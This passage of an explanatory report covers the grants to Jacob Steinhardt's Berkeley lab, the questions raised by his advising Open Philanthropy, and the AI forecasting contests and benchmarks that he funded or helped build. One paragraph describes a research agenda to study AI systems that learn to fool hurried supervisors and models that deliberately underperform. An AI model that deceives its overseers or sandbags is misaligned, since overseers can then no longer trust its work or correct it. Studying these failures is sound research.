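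A closer match is the grant to Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, two Berkeley professors who work on robots. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (2017) records $1,450,016 over four years for research on how a badly specified objective leads a robot to misbehave. Dewey investigated this grant too. Each professor was to spend about a fifth of their time on the research, with help from four graduate students. The grant averaged about $363,000 a year, almost the same as Steinhardt's first grant, although Steinhardt was a new assistant professor and had the money to himself. Open Philanthropy also lists smaller grants of $330,000 each for Dawn Song and David Wagner, who work on making AI models resistant to deliberate attacks, and its *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* records $775,000 for Dragan's lab in February 2025.

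The first grant was generous for a beginner but in line with what Open Philanthropy paid for similar work. The computing grants set Steinhardt's lab apart from other individual professors' labs at Berkeley.

These sums are small for the funder. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), an overview for people seeking or giving money in the field, Coefficient Giving's published AI safety grants came to about $400 million in 2025. The lab's largest grant was well under 1% of that. The next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million.

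### Other funders and Transluce

The National Science Foundation and Schmidt Sciences also support Steinhardt. Schmidt Sciences made him an AI2050 Early Career Fellow in 2023, for a project to build AI systems that discover and explain how other AI systems behave and might fail. People should be able to check the explanations without trusting the system that produced them. Transluce, which he co-founded in 2024, has much the same aim.

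Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving appears to have published a grant to Transluce, though Coefficient Giving does not publish all its grants. In an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, Transluce set a target of $11 million for the year and hoped to raise $2 million of it there. About 20% of its funding was earned revenue. It planned to spend 60% of the new money on expanding its existing research, including a tenfold increase in computing.

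### The call for projects that Steinhardt helped to write

In October 2021, nearly two years into the first grant, Steinhardt was also helping Open Philanthropy decide what research to fund. It had published *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, which invited anyone, inside or outside a university, to apply for up to $1 million over two years. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their designers intend, even when the systems are more capable than the designers. The request covered four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpreting the inner workings of neural networks, and making AI truthful and honest.

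Steinhardt wrote the part on measuring risks, with input from Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (Bergal, 2021) also lists Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy as authors of the published version. In a blog post, *Measuring and forecasting risks from AI*, Steinhardt said he had written it "as part of my work for Open Philanthropy" and that the area could absorb $10 million or more in high-quality research.

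He argued in the post that many machine learning researchers considered dangers such as deception by AI systems speculative, and that more conceptual arguments were unlikely to change their minds. He thought examples would be more convincing, especially if experiments showed the behaviour growing with model size. He responded to the objection that the worst risks can't be measured until they happen by arguing that researchers can study similar failures on a small scale now. For example, they can give an AI system hurried human supervisors and see whether it learns to fool them.

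Steinhardt's *Measuring and forecasting risks* (2021) defined a measurement as any reproducible quantity associated with the phenomenon of interest, which excluded single anecdotes, thought experiments and theorems. He asked how much human feedback AI systems will need as their tasks get harder, and when new abilities appear suddenly. He also wanted ways to detect models that perform worse than they can, such as a coding assistant that writes sound code for an expert but copies a beginner's mistakes. Applicants to the call had to look ahead. An example of a problem had some value, but showing how the problem changes as models grow was better, and describing that change with numbers was best. Looking for deception and finding none would still count as useful.

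Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* put the total awarded in April 2022 at $14,459,002, and Good Ventures later reported $16,604,737. Most of the named recipients worked in other research directions, and only David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan, already a CHAI collaborator, are listed under Steinhardt's. Steinhardt himself is not on Open Philanthropy's list, which may be incomplete.

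### Advising a funder while receiving its money

Steinhardt's roles as adviser and grantee overlapped closely. Robustness and value learning, two of the three topics named in the 2019 grant, were on the list of research areas that he and Amodei had given Open Philanthropy in 2015. When the call came out in 2021, he had an active research grant and a course grant made two months earlier, and Open Philanthropy funded the computing cluster five months later. His part of the call was about whether small errors in a reward lead to large losses, and whether more capable systems make them worse. His lab was studying the same question, and he cited an unnamed conference submission in his blog post, apparently the paper with Pan and Bhatia.

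None of this shows that he had a say in his own grants. Open Philanthropy has published nothing that names him as the investigator of any grant, and the call invited other researchers to compete with his lab on a subject where it had a head start. But a funder can favour an advisor without anyone behaving improperly, because if it learns from him which problems matter, his proposals will look important to it.

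Open Philanthropy did restrict which grants some outsiders could recommend. Its announcement of a $100,000 contract with the forecasting company Metaculus said Carl Shulman had recommended the contract as an "external investigator", someone who examines grants without being full-time staff. External investigators may not recommend grants to organisations they are affiliated with. The announcement doesn't mention technical advisors. On a plain reading, the rule would have stopped Steinhardt from recommending a grant to Berkeley as an external investigator, but not from giving advice that led someone else to recommend one.

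In its general policy, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its grant investigators often have close ties to the people they fund, and required extra disclosure and review from them. Coefficient Giving now applies its disclosure requirement to everyone who investigates or recommends grants, but it's also unclear whether that includes an advisor who only gives an opinion.

These disclosures are mostly internal. Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing them in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. The first grant to Steinhardt's lab came more than two years later, so the lack of a published disclosure is no evidence about what its staff considered. The forum post *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public* complained that Open Philanthropy had not published its full conflict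 of interest policy, although foundations such as Hewlett, Carnegie and Gates had published theirs.

The circle was small. In its advice to applicants for a fellowship, Open Philanthropy named about eight groups that worked on alignment. They included Steinhardt's lab, Anthropic (which Amodei and Olah had helped to found) and Christiano's Alignment Research Center, to which Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in 2022. All four advisors from the MIRI review thus had leading roles in groups on the list. The advice also included research topics that the technical advisors had suggested.

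There is still a good case for consulting such people. When it funded CHAI in 2016, Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic as senior as Russell who was more focused on these risks. If it had refused advice from anyone who might later apply, it would have lost most of the people able to judge the work. Consulting Steinhardt was useful because, in his part of the call, he told applicants which experiments would be informative and which measurements were likely to mislead. Government science agencies also rely on researchers to judge others in their own field, and they manage the conflict by not letting reviewers handle applications in which they have an interest.

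Open Philanthropy may have done the same with Steinhardt, but outsiders can't check. The case for relying on a few experts doesn't justify the lack of disclosure, because Open Philanthropy could have consulted him as much as it liked and still stated, with each grant to his lab, whether he had advised on it. Its Metaculus announcement took only four sentences to name the outside investigator and explain the rule that applied to him.

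## What did the funded AI forecasts predict, and how did they turn out?

Open Philanthropy also paid for AI forecasts that Steinhardt's lab commissioned in 2021, although the money apparently never passed through the lab. The forecasters expected AI to improve at mathematics and exam questions much more slowly than it did. In the first year, a model nearly reached the mathematics score they had predicted for the fourth.

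### The contest

Steinhardt's students wrote six questions and put them to Hypermind, a company that pays forecasters for accurate predictions. Steinhardt introduced the questions in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), a post on his blog, Bounded Regret. Two were about geopolitics. Forecasters had to predict how much computing power the largest Chinese machine learning experiment would use compared with the largest American one, and how much the largest experiment outside both China and the five leading organisations of the time (OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Facebook and Microsoft) would use.

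For the other four questions, forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on a benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH, which Steinhardt's group had released, consists of competition maths problems. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of specialised knowledge, from high school to professional level. The third benchmark tests whether a model can recognise what is happening in a short video. The fourth measures how often a model correctly labels small photographs that an attacker has slightly altered to fool it.

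The rewards for each question totaled $5,000, spread over the four years. With 60 to 70 participants, the average forecaster could expect about $20 per benchmark per year.

Forecasters had to spread their probability over the possible scores. Companies like Hypermind typically pay them according to a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting exactly what they believe. The logarithmic rule, for example, awards the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. *Scoring Rules*, a chapter of the notes for Steinhardt's forecasting course, gives the example of someone who assigns a 20% chance to rain, 30% to snow and 50% to neither. If it snows, that person scores ln 0.3, or about −1.2. Someone who gave snow only a 10% chance scores about −2.3.

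Suppose the first person wants to sound more certain and reports 10%, 10% and 80% instead. Judged by that person's real beliefs, the expected scores are:

honest report: 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.5 ln 0.5 ≈ −1.03

exaggerated report: 0.2 ln 0.1 + 0.3 ln 0.1 + 0.5 ln 0.8 ≈ −1.26

The same holds for any beliefs p and any report q. Reporting q instead of p lowers the expected score by Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) points, which is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise.

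### Who paid

Steinhardt confirmed that Open Philanthropy had funded the forecasts. He was replying to a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a post that Yudkowsky published on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. The commenter had searched Open Philanthropy's grants for Steinhardt's name, found none that fitted, and concluded that it had probably not funded the forecasts. Steinhardt guessed that Open Philanthropy had paid Hypermind directly, which would explain why the search failed.

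One published contract could have funded Steinhardt's forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* records $147,180 in March 2021 for forecasts on AI development, five months before his blog post, but doesn't mention him. The rewards for his six questions came to $30,000, about a fifth of that sum. If this contract did fund them, the rest must have paid for Hypermind's own work or for other forecasts.

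This Hypermind contract is easy to confuse with another, for $121,124, which Open Philanthropy recommended so that Hypermind could collaborate with Metaculus on a larger AI tournament. Muehlhauser was the grant investigator for the $121,124 contract.

### The first year

Steinhardt reviewed the first results in July 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
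| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Robustness to altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. Well-calibrated forecasters should miss this way on about one question in ten, but these forecasters missed on two of four.

The results on MATH were the bigger surprise. The best score was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the forecasters expected 21% by 2023, 31% by 2024 and 52% by 2025. Steinhardt thought this was too fast, and wrote in 2021 that he was really curious how the forecasters were reasoning. Google's Minerva model then scored 50.3%, close to what they had expected for 2025.

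Google announced Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. A day earlier the record was still about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic, so the size of the miss was partly due to chance. But the forecasters had given almost no probability to such a jump, and they had reasons to allow for one. Few people had yet tried to build a model that did well on MATH, and scores on a new benchmark can rise quickly once people try. One reader of Steinhardt's review pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, an older language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

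Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had simply done a poor job. The rewards were small, Hypermind's website limited how widely forecasters could spread their probability, and the forecasters may have been better at geopolitics than at AI. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. The group used software without that limit, and the MATH score of 50.3% was already around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. Eli Lifland, who had taken part in the contest, thought the limit might explain his miss on MMLU but very probably not the one on MATH.

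Only the result on altered images was below the forecast. Steinhardt found it somewhat worrying that capabilities were advancing faster than expected while a safety property lagged. The evidence for the lag is thin because it comes from one benchmark, where the forecast was less than four points too high and the result was within the forecasters' interval. His review left out the two questions about computing power.

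### The second year

Steinhardt suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse than the forecasters, but hardly any had recorded their predictions. So in July 2022 he published his own predictions for the June 2023 scores.

By then GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU, and a system that OpenAI built on GPT-4 had scored 69.6% on MATH. Steinhardt did well on both. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU. The combined forecast of Metaculus users was similar to his and slightly more accurate. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but badly missed on MMLU again, although they had a month longer. Steinhardt had already warned publicly that their MMLU median of 72.5% looked too low, because just combining the strengths of two existing models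 would give about 74%.

He also checked his reasoning and found that he had listed most of the sources of improvement correctly, but had forgotten that developers would both make later models bigger and train them on more data.

The fourth group is harder to rank because it was asked about MATH and MMLU in 2024, not 2023. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, ran a tournament between specialists and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting many kinds of events. Steinhardt could only compare their forecasts with forecasts for 2024 that Metaculus users made a year later. On that basis he ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the tournament's AI experts, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last. He was judging his own forecasts along with the others, and he acknowledged that two questions were not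 many.

Later results support the part of his ranking that he had to estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts had given the eventual outcomes on MATH and MMLU probabilities of 21.4% and 25%, while the superforecasters had given them 9.3% and 7.2%. The experts' advantage was confined to AI, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered climate technology and weapons. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

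Both benchmarks are now too easy to tell the leading models apart. Hypermind's forecasters had predicted 52% on MATH for 2025, but models that year scored above 97% on a 500-question sample of it. The best models also score above 90% on MMLU.

### The larger tournament

The four capability questions in Steinhardt's contest were all about benchmarks, so the contest can't show whether forecasters underestimated AI in general. Open Philanthropy's tournament with Metaculus covered a wider range of topics. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had a clear answer by June 2023.

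The forecasts had no overall bias because opposite errors offset each other. Metaculus users underestimated progress on benchmarks, as Hypermind's forecasters had, but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They may also have been slightly too optimistic about economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies.

The results could mean that AI was improving quickly on tests while its effects elsewhere lagged behind. Prieto was wary of this interpretation because some of the measures other than tests had little to do with AI progress. The questions on computing power, for instance, relied on a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also closed before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

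The forecasts were not especially good, despite the prize money. About 70% of them beat a guess that treated every answer in the allowed range as equally likely, and their average score was well below the usual score for such questions on Metaculus.

### Did the forecasters lean towards the funder's views?

In a 2025 post, Yudkowsky complained that before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy had expected advanced AI too late, with a median forecast of about 30 years away, and had underestimated the chance of catastrophe. He also thought that these beliefs had controlled its funding, and he invited people to prove him wrong.

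In the discussion, he extended the complaint to the people Open Philanthropy paid. He suspected that it selected those who shared its outlook and that the rest knew what it wanted to hear. As an example, he said a funder could hire superforecasters and be told that AI had a 1% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The 1% figure apparently came from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, where superforecasters actually estimated 2.3%.

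The commenter who had searched for the grant replied that the superforecasters had expected much slower progress than Open Philanthropy did, and would have predicted faster progress if they had wanted to please it. Open Philanthropy had planned since 2016 for at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. In 2020 an Open Philanthropy report had predicted that a developer would spend $1 billion on training a single model by 2025. The superforecasters, asked in 2022, expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. The commenter thought a simpler explanation was that nearly everyone had underestimated AI, and cited Steinhardt's contest, where forecasters made the same mistake without Open Philanthropy's money.

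Yudkowsky answered that a funder may want to hear a particular kind of disagreement. Open Philanthropy had held a competition for essays that challenged its views on AI, and according to him all the prize money went to entries arguing that AI would arrive later or pose less risk. He suggested that forecasters could have picked up on this preference, but conceded that the superforecasters might simply have made an honest but terrible forecast. The commenter was not persuaded that forecasters had responded to such a signal, because an equally plausible story could be told in the opposite direction.

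Steinhardt told the commenter that Open Philanthropy had funded his contest too, so it could no longer serve as the independent case. He doubted the money had affected the answers, and guessed that it had mainly led him to use Hypermind instead of Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. In retrospect, he said, his forecasters "seemed not super good at AI questions", or had not tried hard enough. But the AI specialists he consulted as a check were also surprised. He thought the better forecasters differed from the rest mainly in how quickly they adjusted after the first surprise.

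The contest still counts against Yudkowsky's suspicion, because its forecasters predicted faster progress than Steinhardt, who had commissioned the forecasts, expected. A proper scoring rule would also have lowered their expected winnings if they misreported their beliefs, though only slightly at $20 a question. Open Philanthropy also doesn't seem to have encouraged its grantees to defer to it. A commenter who had worked at CHAI recalled asking someone at Open Philanthropy for an opinion. The person declined to give one because Open Philanthropy did not want the people it funded to adapt to its beliefs.

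### Teaching people and machines to forecast

The forecasting course grew out of an Open Philanthropy call for university courses on subjects relevant to its grants. Steinhardt developed it with Danny Hernandez and Yan Zhang, and they knew of no earlier class like it. It used few statistical models, because those need a lot of closely related data and important questions often have fewer than ten comparable cases. *Course Overview* sets out three steps: learn enough to have a general picture of the problem, list the considerations relevant to the answer, and turn them into probabilities.

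The overview's example is a forecast, made on 17 January 2022, of how many Covid cases officials would report a week later. A student would need to know how epidemics spread and that a backlog of tests could distort the count. According to the notes, once students have practiced putting probabilities on their hunches for a few hours, their worst errors come from missing something like the backlog. Students made forecasts every week and competed with their instructors on a public leaderboard.

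The lab was also trying to automate forecasting. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), which Steinhardt co-wrote, introduced Autocast, a collection of thousands of forecasting questions with an archive of news articles. Models did much worse than people on it. Steinhardt remarked that this had also been true of the MATH benchmark a year earlier.

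In 2024 Danny Halawi, Steinhardt and two colleagues published a system that searches for relevant news, has language models reason about it and combines their forecasts. On average, the system came close to the combined judgement of people on forecasting websites. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools later listed it among existing work in the area.

Open Philanthropy recommended the $100,000 for a benchmark through a programme for testing AI agents on consequential real-world tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute received the money to work with Steinhardt's lab, and the result appears to be ForecastBench, whose authors include Halawi and two others who built the 2024 system. ForecastBench has a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions, all about events that have not happened yet, so that the answers cannot already be in a model's training data.

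It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters 0.017 points ahead of the best models. Models had improved by 0.015 points in the previous year, and the institute projected that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026.

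AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters by July. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best system comes from the company Cassi AI. Like the lab's 2024 system, it searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites, which often concern one-off events and so require more judgement than extending a data series.

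The human data are the weak part of this comparison. Superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, on different questions from the models, so the institute has to adjust statistically for how hard each set was. Hatch made this objection in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* on behalf of Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in human forecasters. The institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls for an open contest in which people and models forecast side by side.

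Metaculus had already run a similar test. Between January and April 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems answered the same 99 questions. The professionals won by 1.25 points, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, and chance could easily explain the smaller margin. Individually, however, nine of the ten professionals finished ahead of every AI system.

Meanwhile, Coefficient Giving was closing the programme that had funded much of this kind of work. Open Philanthropy had recommended more than $10 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute alone. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving was still taking applications for $8–10 million in grants for AI tools that forecast or reason well. On 25 February, less than three weeks after the deadline, it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would support fewer of those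 projects than planned. It gave no reason. The fund has been inactive since 30 March, but Coefficient Giving still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI risk fund.
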